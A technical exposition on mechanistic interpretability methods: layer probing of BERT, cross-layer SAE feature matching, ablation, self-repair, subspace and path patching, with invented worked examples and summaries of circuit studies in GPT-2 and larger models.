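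The best-known claim of this type concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT's attention runs in both directions across a sentence, so only the layer part of the ordering rule applies to it. In 2019, Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick argued that BERT had learned to follow the steps of the classical language-processing pipeline in order: parts of speech, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

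They used eight tasks and two measures on a 24-layer BERT. For the "centre of gravity", a probe learned how much weight to give each layer, and they averaged the layer numbers using these weights. For the "expected layer", they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the one before. If $S(\ell)$ is the score with access up to layer $\ell$, then

$$E=\frac{\sum_{\ell}\ell\,[S(\ell)-S(\ell-1)]}{\sum_{\ell}[S(\ell)-S(\ell-1)]}$$

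Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, compared both measures with the proposed order. The expected layer had a correlation of 0.933 with that order, but the centre of gravity had a correlation of only 0.319, which was not statistically significant. They also argued that the expected layer is hard to interpret, because layer numbers give an order but not a distance. The largest single improvement came in the first four layers on all eight tasks, and in the first layer on six of them.

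A hypothetical example shows how the expected layer can mislead. One task gains 10 points at layer 1 and none afterwards, so its expected layer is 1. Another gains 10 points at layer 1 and half a point at each of layers 5 to 24. Its expected layer is 7.75, even though half of its total gain came at layer 1. The BERT tasks later in the pipeline had more evenly spread gains, so a late expected layer may show only that a task draws on many layers.

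Niu and colleagues also re-examined a 2019 analysis by Ganesh Jawahar and colleagues, which had placed surface information such as sentence length in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Accuracy on all three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones peaked in the same range, layers 6 to 9. On a task about verb tense, accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11.

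They then built a probe called GridLoc, which learns separate layer and token weights for each sentence, and trained it on the ten tasks with 20 random seeds and 30 training rounds per seed. They ranked the tasks by the layer with the most weight and compared this ranking with the proposed order, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.503 for all the tasks, but 0.134 without the surface tasks. The layer with the most weight also varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of up to about 2.4 layers in a 12-layer model.

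Surface information tends to come early in BERT, but the evidence that syntax comes before meaning is weak. The results would also fit a model that develops the two in parallel. Tenney and colleagues reported that BERT often revises lower-level decisions using higher-level information, so even on their account, influence runs in both directions.

The dispute also showed that a probe's score depends on how well the probe learns and generalises, as well as on what the model represents. Scores often fell when a probe could read one more layer, even though it had at least as much information as before.

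### Newer evidence on the order of concepts

*Derivational Probing* (2025) used the expected layer to study how BERT builds sentence structure. Smaller structures, such as the phrase around the subject, had lower expected layers than the links between the main verb and its direct dependents. This held for all four sentence types and both sizes of BERT tested. The result is plausible, but the expected layer's weakness applies here too, since late gains on the larger structure could produce the same result even if both began to form at the same time.

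In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) compared 58 properties of words across ten models, including Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. Word frequency tended to be most readable in early layers, and properties such as concreteness and emotional tone in later ones. The order was at least moderately similar for every pair of models, with rank correlations above 0.30 and in some cases above 0.70. But the apparent locations depended heavily on whether the model read each word alone, in a fixed question or in ordinary sentences, and this choice mattered about as much as the choice of model. With surrounding context, probes kept 80–90% of their peak performance through large parts of the network, so even a consistent order of peaks doesn't imply that a model finishes computing one property before it starts on the next.

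Some properties have no clear starting point. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani probed 25 models and found that inflection, such as tense or number, was readable at every depth, while word identity was prominent early and then faded. They also found that some models compress their activations strongly in the middle layers, where steering worked less well even though probe accuracy stayed high. Information that a probe can read easily may therefore be hard to use for changing the model's behaviour.

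A model may also make little use of information that a probe can read. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) tested 32 models and found that how well probes could read syntax did not predict how well the models handled syntax. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual features and defined a concept's "belief point" as the layer where its average probe score rises most steeply. For truthfulness, this was layer 14 in Gemma-2-2B but layer 1 in Llama-3.2-1B.

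In Gemma, Palit and colleagues ablated the features that contributed to the toxicity probe but not to the next token. The probe's average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the next token never changed. Ablating the features that contributed only to the next token changed the token every time but barely changed the probe score. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where ablating the features that contributed only to the probe changed the token in 25% of cases. These tests cover only the next token, so the toxicity features could still affect later tokens.

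### Matching and predicting features between layers

Other researchers order individual features instead of concepts, by linking each layer's features to those of the next. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* did this in GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features at each of 12 layers. It measured the correlation between features in adjacent layers and how often each was active when the other was. It found many duplicates, including a feature for panic that had a correlation of at least 0.96 with its match in the next layer at every step from layer 0 to layer 5.

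Other links looked like small computations. A layer-2 feature for Estonia was almost never active without two layer-1 features, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. This pattern resembles an AND gate, which responds only when both inputs are present, but the word "Estonia" could also produce it by activating all three features on its own. In an ablation check, correlation was only weakly related to causal effect. The links run from layer 1 to layer 2 only because layer 1 comes first.

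Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, build the connection into the training of the features. After a first phase of ordinary training, they start at the last layer and work backwards:

1. They train the last layer's features to reproduce the model's output probabilities, then freeze them.
2. At the layer below, up to 32 active features predict the next layer's residual stream.
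3. The next layer's frozen encoder turns this prediction into features, and training reduces the difference between these and the features that the real activations produce.
4. They freeze this layer as well and move down to the one below it.

Kaneko and colleagues summarise the links between layers $t$ and $t+1$ in a matrix, $M^{(t)}=W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t+1)}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(t)}$. Each entry measures how well the direction one feature writes matches the direction a feature in the next layer responds to. They describe this as potential coupling, not an exact causal contribution, partly because it ignores which features are active on a given input. Across eight models, their method produced stronger links between adjacent layers than existing methods did. They acknowledge that the training partly rewards stronger links directly, and treat their experiments on the model's output as the main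 independent evidence.

A large entry in $M$ can also come from a correlation. The features at one position have to predict all of the next layer's activations there, including what attention brings in from other tokens. Suppose a "capital" feature is active at the token "is" just before attention brings "Texas" over from "Dallas". If the two often occur together in the training text, "capital" can learn to predict "Texas" without contributing to it.

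As with the GPT-2 links, the direction comes from the order of the layers, not from the prediction, because one could instead train features to predict those of the layer below.

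## Changing one feature and measuring the others

The order of layers shows which way an influence between two features could run. To find out whether the influence exists, researchers change the earlier feature and rerun the rest of the model. With SAE features, the experiment has five steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt up to the earlier layer and encode the activation vector $h$ at one token position into feature activations $z$. Save the reconstruction error $e$, the part of $h$ that the SAE misses.
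2. Change one activation from $z_i$ to $z_i'$. Ablation sets it to zero, and steering raises, lowers or reverses it.
3. Decode the edited features and add $e$ back.
4. Run the later layers on the result.
5. Encode the activations at the later layer, and subtract each feature's value in the unedited run.

If we left out the error in step 3, the later features would change even when we had edited nothing, because an SAE's reconstruction is never perfect. With the error included, everything except the edited feature cancels out. The edit then amounts to adding a multiple of that feature's output direction $d_i$, and the effect on a later feature $j$ is the difference between two runs:

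$$h' = h + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i, \qquad \Delta_{i\to j} = z_j(h') - z_j(h)$$

Features of a cross-layer transcoder write to several layers at once, so editing them takes a more constrained procedure.

In the invented example, on a prompt where A ("Dallas") is 1 and nothing else activates B ("Texas"), B is 0.8 and C ("say Austin") is 0.9.

| Feature ablated | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
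| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Ablating A lowers C by 0.9. Ablating B lowers C by 0.4 and doesn't change A. These are total effects, and measuring the effect along a single path requires path patching. Unlike regression, ablation can also test whether a hidden variable drives both A and B. If one did, B would stay at 0.8 after we ablated A.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, usually prefer to replace an activation with its value from a similar prompt rather than with zero. Replacing the "Dallas" activations with those from a prompt about Oakland changes the city but keeps the grammar and the request for a capital. They also point out that the measured outcome can be something inside the model, such as the activation of an SAE feature. A test of direction between features needs this kind of measurement, because a change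 in the model's answer doesn't show which features changed.

### Testing two concepts in both directions

Because a concept may have features at several layers, we can test for influence between two concepts in both directions. We change the "Dallas" feature at an early layer and measure the "Texas" feature at a later one, then change "Texas" at the early layer and measure "Dallas" at the later one.

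The raw effects aren't comparable, because features have different scales. One solution is to divide each change by the feature's standard deviation $s$ on ordinary text:

$$E_{A\to B}=\frac{\Delta B_{\text{late}}\,/\,s(B_{\text{late}})}{\Delta A_{\text{early}}\,/\,s(A_{\text{early}})}$$

Suppose that lowering the early "Dallas" feature by one standard deviation (4) lowers the late "Texas" feature by 5. The late "Texas" feature has a standard deviation of 10, so the normalised effect is 0.5. In the other direction, lowering the early "Texas" feature by one standard deviation (8) lowers the late "Dallas" feature by 0.2. The late "Dallas" feature has a standard deviation of 2, so the normalised effect is 0.1. Per raw unit, "Dallas" seems to affect "Texas" 50 times as strongly as the reverse, but after normalising the ratio is only 5.

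A lopsided result like this one suggests that the influence runs mainly from "Dallas" to "Texas" between these two layers and on these prompts. It could run the other way between other layers, so the test is worth repeating on several pairs.

An even result may mean that the concepts reinforce each other, as "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" did in one of the replacement models. The two features may also have overlapping directions, so that editing either one changes both, or the edits may damage the model in general. In the last case, equally large edits to unrelated features should have similar effects.

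A null result is the hardest to interpret. There may be no influence, or the influence may have finished before the early layer, or a second feature may have carried the same information. We also can't ablate a concept that was inactive at the early layer. If "Texas" was inactive there, we can steer it upwards and see whether "Dallas" changes, but a change would show only that "Texas" can affect "Dallas", not that it did on this prompt.

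### An early comparison of correlation and ablation

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* used the five-step procedure to check its links between features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small. The researchers divided the scores from each of four similarity measures, including correlation and overlap in activity, into ten equal bins, such as correlations between 0.1 and 0.2. For each bin, they drew ten random feature pairs from each of the 11 pairs of adjacent layers, 110 in total. They then ablated the earlier feature in each pair and recorded the average change in the later one.

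The average effect rose with all four measures, though least clearly with overlap. The paper presents the results only as boxplots and concludes that the measures are at least weak indicators of causal effect. Even this may overstate their value, because the most similar pairs include near-copies, such as the chain of "panic" features. Ablating one of those also removes its copy from the next layer, so part of the rise probably reflects copying. The researchers also used the absolute value of each change, so the results don't show whether one feature activates or suppresses another.

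Ablation can miss the influence of "sibling" features, a limitation the paper acknowledges. If two earlier features can each activate a later one, ablating only one leaves the later feature active, so each appears to have no effect.

### Features that predict but barely influence

Some features track a concept closely but have little effect when researchers change them. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) reports clear examples in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. In a language of arithmetic expressions, one SAE feature was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression to be complete. The researchers fixed this feature at its maximum, at zero and at the negative of its maximum, then let the model finish four incomplete sequences. The model added the correct number of expressions every time (4, 1, 2 and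 8), whatever the feature's value. It must somehow track how many expressions are missing, so other features probably carried that information. Fixing an "adjective" feature at values across its range also had essentially no visible effect on the share of adjectives in the generated sentences.

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for features behind wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two Gemma 3 models. Classifiers trained on SAE activations at the last token of the prompt gave a wrong answer a higher score than a right one about 72% of the time, where chance is 50%. They discarded features that mostly reflected the prompt's format, its topic or the option letters. They then edited 55 of the rest one at a time, setting each to zero or to its mean, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations.

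Editing the chosen features at tokens in the question or answer options switched 0.189% of initially wrong runs to the right answer, compared with 0.058% for randomly chosen active features. The chosen features also shifted the score gap between the right answer and the best wrong one slightly more, by an average of 0.187 compared with 0.146. At the last token, however, the random features had the larger effect. Rewording the prompt or reordering the options sometimes reversed the direction of the effects. So the features had some influence, but far less than their ability to predict errors would suggest.

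*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu et al., 2026) tested features that respond to a single word. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, ablating these features lowered the model's logit for that word (its raw score for the word as the next token) significantly more than ablating comparable features did. In Gemma-2-2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers changed this score 13 to 30 times as much as those in the first quarter, but early ablations disrupted the layers in between far more. An experiment that measures only the output would therefore underestimate the influence of early features.

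The results also varied with the family of SAEs. For each ablated feature, Cho and colleagues checked whether the rest of the activation vector still pointed to the same word. The word's rank stayed within twice its original value for 96–98% of features in LlamaScope SAEs, and for 62–71% in most of the Gemma SAEs. The LlamaScope SAEs were trained for a different base model, so the choice of SAE may not explain the whole difference. But even within Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, features for the same words had different effects under two families of SAEs.

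### Redundancy

The sibling problem is easy to reproduce in the invented example. Add a second "Texas" feature, B′, which is also 0.8 on our prompt, and let "say Austin" respond to whichever of the two is larger:

$$C = 0.5A + 0.5\max(B, B')$$

| Ablated | C | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 0 |
| B and B′ | 0.5 | −0.4 |

Ablating any one feature alone has no visible effect, even though "Texas" contributes 0.4 to "say Austin". Someone who tested the features one by one would conclude that the model gets from Dallas to Austin without using "Texas".

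This is an OR gate, since either feature is enough. For such cases, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend copying features into a run where they are absent. On a prompt where all these features are at zero, copying in B = 0.8 raises C to 0.4, and copying in B′ does the same. If C were instead an AND gate that needed both "Texas" and "capital", ablating either would lower it, but copying in only one would do nothing. Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary in the original run, and copying it into another run tests whether it is sufficient there, so neither result implies the other.

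Testing features in pairs would also reveal the siblings, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of features. The 134 features active on an average token in the Gemma 2 27B run form 8,911 pairs, and testing pairs may not be enough because there could be three or more siblings.

### Self-repair

In the OR example, the spare feature is active all along. In a language model, other components may also change what they do after an ablation and make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

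The best-known case is in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, contribute much of this prediction by copying the name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the logit for "Mary" is normally 2.57 higher than the logit for "John", and that removing all three heads changes this gap by only 0.28. Eight backup heads compensate for the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

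Larger models do this too. Thomas McGrath and colleagues called it the Hydra effect in 2023. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, McGrath's team found that backups restored about 70% of the lost contribution. The remaining 30% is often large enough to detect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for every attention head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text, focusing on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most. Other components compensated imperfectly for many of the heads in later layers, so removing those heads still had a small effect.

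In some cases, the "repair" comes from heads suppressing the answer less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of a word the model is already about to predict. When the name movers are removed, the model favors "Mary" less strongly, so these two heads suppress it less. They account for 39% of the self-repair in this task, while the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

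Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the general explanation. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict, and they varied the signal in these core neurons in small steps. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 is the original signal, 0 is the midpoint between a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 is the signal from the counterpart. For most of the later components they tested, the contribution to the correct verdict followed a straight line:

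$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Suppose $\mathrm{own}=1$ and $\gamma=-2$. In the unedited model, the component contributes $1-2=-1$, so it opposes the verdict. At a dose of 0, it contributes 1. A single ablation would make it look like a backup that had switched on, even though it responds to the core neurons in the same way at every dose. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

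Of the 81 components that the core neurons could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at other doses. In the GPT-2 task, seven of the ten testable heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The other three could be true backups. The 81 components came from a list of those that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may be different elsewhere.

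A true backup could be inactive until something fails. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore measure each candidate's effect twice, once with the main components present and once with them removed, and score the candidate by how much its effect grows. In the OR example, ablating B′ has no effect while B is present but lowers C by 0.4 once B is gone. Ablating an irrelevant feature would have no effect either time. On GPT-2 small, this score ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the score depended on which heads they removed.

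Self-repair interferes less with determining the direction of influence if we measure the features between the ablation and the output. If ablating A makes a later feature B rise, then A influences B by suppressing it, directly or indirectly. Features after the repair are harder to assess because they may barely change even though A normally drives them.

### Changes outside the natural range

Suppose "Texas" responds only to the part of "Dallas" above 2, and "Dallas" never exceeds 1 on real text. Steering "Dallas" to 5 raises "Texas" by 3, but "Dallas" never has this effect on real text. Ablation can also produce an unnatural state. Zero is an ordinary value for most SAE features, but "Dallas" may never be active on real text while "Texas" is at zero. For neurons and attention heads, zero has no special meaning, and Ahmad and colleagues found that the same ablation changes a component by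 different amounts on different prompts, sometimes by an amount outside the natural range.

The size of an edit can reverse its apparent effect. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose strongest examples were statements such as a model saying that it is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of replies to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. When they added 500 units of the feature, the model tended to switch to the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though often not coherently. Although the feature seemed to represent these disclaimers, adding 1,000 units of it eliminated them. That is a very large edit, since the model's activation vectors had an average length of about 1,577 at that layer.

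They also pushed down three features that seemed interchangeable. Pushing down any one by 500 units left recipes and car-repair instructions intact, while pushing down all three filled the text with placeholders. To test whether size alone was responsible, they added random directions that distorted the vector by the same amount. Placeholders appeared in 7 of 72 replies with the three features and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions, so the direction mattered as well as the size. However, these edits subtract a fixed amount whether or not the features are active, so they show that the combination is damaging but not that the model normally depends on it.

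A researcher can reduce these problems by trying several edit sizes within the range that occurs on real text. If the effect is a normal part of the computation, it should usually change smoothly with the size of the edit. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that larger edits had larger effects on average, but the effect grew steadily with steering strength in only 51.8% of feature-prompt combinations.

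### Edits that spill over

An edit can also change features the researcher meant to leave alone, because feature directions often overlap. If the "Dallas" and "Texas" directions have length 1 and an inner product of 0.3, adding 1 unit of "Dallas" also adds 0.3 along the "Texas" direction before any later layer runs. The residual stream carries this change forward, where it can look like an influence of "Dallas" on "Texas". Adding 1 unit of "Texas" likewise adds 0.3 along the "Dallas" direction, so the overlap pushes the two-way test towards an even result. Measuring "Texas" at the edited layer, immediately after the edit, would reveal the problem.

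Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derive a limit on this kind of interference in a simplified linear model. For an edit of size $\delta$ to a feature with direction $f_j$, the part of the limit that comes from the edit is proportional to

$$\delta^2\sum_{k\neq j}\langle f_k,f_j\rangle^2$$

Doubling the edit therefore quadruples this term, and the term is zero if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others. When a dictionary has more features than the vector has dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles to each other, but training can bring them closer to that.

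Miller and colleagues retrained an SAE with a penalty on overlapping directions, inserted it into Gemma 2 2B and adapted the model to work with it. In one word problem, they replaced a feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about "Aquaman" instead and still reached the correct answer, 624. Stronger penalties made such edits more isolated without reducing accuracy on a mathematics test. But an influence found in the adapted model may not exist in the original one.

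### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers can also patch a single direction that they have found without an SAE. For a unit vector $v$, they replace the part of one prompt's activation that lies along $v$ with the corresponding part from another prompt:

$$h_2' = h_2 + (v^\top h_1 - v^\top h_2)\,v$$

Distributed alignment search trains $v$ so that the patch changes the model's output in the intended way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a successful patch may create an influence that the model doesn't normally have.

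Patching along a direction can activate a later feature that neither prompt activates on its own, as an example with a two-number vector shows. Suppose the first number is 1 on a Dallas prompt and 0 on an Oakland prompt, but has no effect on later computation. The second number can activate "say Austin", but it is 0 on both prompts. The vectors are then (1, 0) and (0, 0), and neither activates "say Austin". The Dallas vector has a component of $1/\sqrt2$ along $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and the Oakland vector has none, so patching from Dallas to Oakland along $v$ changes the Oakland vector to (0.5, 0.5), which activates "say Austin". The patch has used a difference in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second, which can affect the output but normally doesn't vary.

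Makelov and colleagues found such directions in tasks about facts and in GPT-2's name task, where they lay in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing. To test a direction $v$, they removed the part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero and patched along the rest. If the effect mostly vanished, they treated the direction as illusory. They argued that when one component passes information to another, most MLP layers between them should contain such directions.

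*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) shows that this test can reject a correct answer. It uses Makelov and colleagues' toy network, in which an input $x$ produces the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is twice the second value plus the third. The third value carries the signal, so both sides regard (0, 0, 1) as a sound direction. Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. After removing the part of the direction that the output ignores, the same patch raises the output only to 1.8. The effect falls by 80%, so the test would wrongly classify the direction as an illusion.

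Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the MLP directions produced the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model gets 91.6% of cases right on the task. They read this as a failure to find any relevant structure, but Makelov and colleagues had used a different measure, which was how far the patch moved the scores of the two names. More fundamentally, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how the network represents information.

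Makelov and colleagues' warning still holds for questions of direction. In the two-number example, replacing Oakland with Dallas in the prompt never changes "say Austin" through this layer, so it would be wrong to report the influence found by patching as part of the model's normal computation. But Wu and colleagues' example shows that the proposed test is unreliable. Checking whether the patched activation is natural is also unreliable, since patching along their sound direction produces (1, 0, 5), which no input to the toy network would produce. SAE features are probably less prone to the problem, because they are trained to reconstruct activations, not to change the output. But searching for the features with the strongest steering effects could reintroduce it. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2's residual stream that they considered faithful, and they supported this with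 experiments on the model's internal steps as well as its output.

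## Separating direct influence from influence through a third feature

In the invented example, ablating "Dallas" (A) lowers "say Austin" (C) by 0.9, but three different structures would produce that result. A may affect C only through "Texas" (B), in a chain. It may affect B and C separately, in a fork. Or it may affect C both directly and through B, as it does in the example.

| Structure | Change in B when A falls from 1 to 0 | Change in C | Change in C with B held at 0.8 |
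|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: B = 0.8A, C = 1.125B | −0.8 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Fork: B = 0.8A, C = 0.9A | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Both: B = 0.8A, C = 0.5A + 0.5B | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.5 |

Ablating B as well would reveal the fork, because B has no effect on C there. The chain is harder to distinguish from the third structure, because B affects C in both. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a version of the third structure in which B reads A's signal and boosts or dampens A's effect on C. They note that this looks the same as a chain if we patch one component at a time. To separate the two, we have to change A while preventing the change from passing through B, as in the last column.

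### Path patching, pass by pass

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to do this for attention heads. The method needs an original input, an altered version of it, a sender and a receiver, and it takes four forward passes:

1. Run the model on the altered input and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the original input and save those too.
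3. Run the original input again with the sender set to its value from the altered input and every other head frozen at its original value. Record the input that the receiver would get.
4. Run the original input a final time, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Compute everything after it as usual and compare the output with that of the second pass.

The receiver can be an input to one or more heads, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits.

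Suppose the original prompt is about Dallas and the altered one is about Oakland, where A, B and C are all zero. With A as the sender and C as the receiver, the third pass sets A to 0 and freezes B at 0.8. This lowers C from 0.9 to 0.4, so A's direct effect is 0.5. With B as the receiver, the third pass gives B = 0. The fourth pass uses that value for B and keeps A at 1, which lowers C from 0.9 to 0.5, so A's effect through B is 0.4.

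The third pass is enough to show whether one feature drives another. The fourth shows whether that link affects the output, so even a strong link would score zero if the receiving feature had no effect on the output.

Path patching separates direct links from those that run through a third feature, which ablation alone does not do. The architecture fixes the order of sender and receiver in advance, so path patching doesn't determine which way a link runs. The automated version in *APP* (2025), for example, is limited to senders in layers below the receiver.

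We can also use the method to test a complete hypothesis. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) alters the paths that the hypothesis treats as unimportant and holds the important ones constant. If the hypothesis is correct, the result should not change. To test the claim that "Dallas" acts only through "Texas", we would alter the direct path from A to C. In the invented example, C would fall by 0.5, which would refute the claim.

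### What counts as direct

In the third pass, Wang and colleagues freeze the other attention heads but recompute the MLPs and the normalisation. They count an effect as direct if it passes through no other attention head, even if it passes through several MLPs. If B were a feature inside an MLP, their procedure would let the change in A pass through B and give a direct effect of 0.9. Freezing the MLPs as well would give 0.5, so researchers who report a direct effect should state which components they froze.

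Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do their task after they removed any single MLP except the first, but not after they removed all the later ones together. Some of the links they drew between attention heads may therefore depend on MLPs that their diagram omits.

The same problem arises within a single attention head, whose output depends on both its attention weights and the content it copies. Suppose a head at "is" gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.6 and copies a value of 1, so it contributes 0.6. Changing the sender would lower the weight to 0.2 and the value to 0.5.

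| Frozen | Contribution after the change | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Value | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.5 |

The two separate effects add up to 0.7, more than the combined effect of 0.5, because the head multiplies the weight by the value.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) freezes attention weights to study patches along learned directions, the kind at issue in the dispute over subspace patching. It shows that such a patch can raise a head's attention to a position even where patching the whole activation vector would not change it. Freezing the weights separates this effect from any change in what the head copies.

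### Queries, keys and values

An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it can read from, and gives larger weights to better matches. It then uses these weights to mix the value vectors from those positions. A researcher can patch a path into the query, key or value input separately, and each patch tests for a different kind of influence.

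| Receiver | Position of the sender's effect | What the sender changes | Possible case on the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The reading position, "is" | Which positions match best | A "capital" feature directs attention to place names |
| Key | A source position, "Dallas" | How much attention that position attracts | A "place name" feature makes "Dallas" easier to find |
| Value | A source position, "Dallas" | What the head copies | A "Texas" feature supplies content to "is" |

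A feature can strongly affect a later one through queries and keys without passing on any of its own content. In the table, "capital" would help activate "Texas" features at "is" even though it carries no information about Texas.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to study how GPT-2 small does the Mary-and-John task, known as indirect-object identification. The sentence names John twice, so the model should complete it with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the incorrect one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. The altered inputs kept the sentence structure but used three unrelated names.

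They worked backwards from the output. At each step they tested many heads as senders, then used those with large effects as the receivers for the next step. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Receiver | Main senders | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Queries of the name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, the S-inhibition heads | Reduce attention to "John" |
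| Values of the S-inhibition heads | Two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads | Signal that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| Keys of the induction heads | 2.2 and 4.11, the previous-token heads | Mark the word after the first "John" |

The first step also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that push against the correct name.

To find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with ones from sentences in which the position of the first "John", the name itself, or both gave misleading information. The logit difference approximately followed

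$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ works the same way for the name, with 0 for an unrelated name. Reversing both signals changed the difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now preferred "John". The influence on the name movers is thus mostly information about where a name appeared, and only partly about which name it was.

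The full circuit has 26 heads, including the backup heads. Replacing the activation of each head outside the circuit with its average preserved 87% of the logit difference. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* notes that this score compares averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

In a harder test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then compared the results. When they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, they found gaps in logit difference of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The circuit therefore explains the intact model's average performance well but does not reliably predict what happens when parts are removed.

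If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. As predicted, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong preferences from 0.7% to 23.4%. With a sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4%.

### The rebinding circuit

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) applied path patching to four larger models. In a typical prompt, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompt then swaps the contents of R and S and asks what is in R. A model might update its record of every box as soon as it reads the swap, or it might keep the original record and apply the swap only when it answers.

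They patched paths into queries and values in five stages, working back from the answer. The result was a chain of head groups, labelled from E, the earliest, to A, which retrieves the object:

$$E \xrightarrow{\text{value}} D \xrightarrow{\text{query}} C \xrightarrow{\text{value}} B \xrightarrow{\text{query}} A \rightarrow \text{answer}$$

Group D passes on information about the swap, C uses it to find the right box, and B directs A to the object that was originally in that box. This supports the second account, in which the model applies the swap when it retrieves the answer.

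In Gemma 2 9B, a circuit of 38 of the 672 heads had 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. None of the 38 heads belongs to group E, so the first link in the chain is missing for this model. The search also followed an earlier study in using five roles and in how many heads it kept at each stage, so the number of links depends partly on how the search was designed.

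Oh and Demberg then tested what group B contributes. They took its attention patterns from a prompt with the boxes in a different order and inserted them into the original run. The logit for "rabbit", the object at the position these patterns pointed to, rose by 6.79. As a control, they took the patterns from a prompt that kept the order but replaced the sock with an egg, and the logit for "egg" rose by only 0.26. Group B therefore seems to determine where the model reads, not what it copies.

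If group B works by matching queries to keys, changing either should redirect its attention, and changing both to match should return its attention to the original target. In Gemma 2 9B, changing the query switched the most-attended box or object in 47% of cases, and changing the keys switched it in 31%. Changing both switched it in only 12%, close to the 6% for a random edit.

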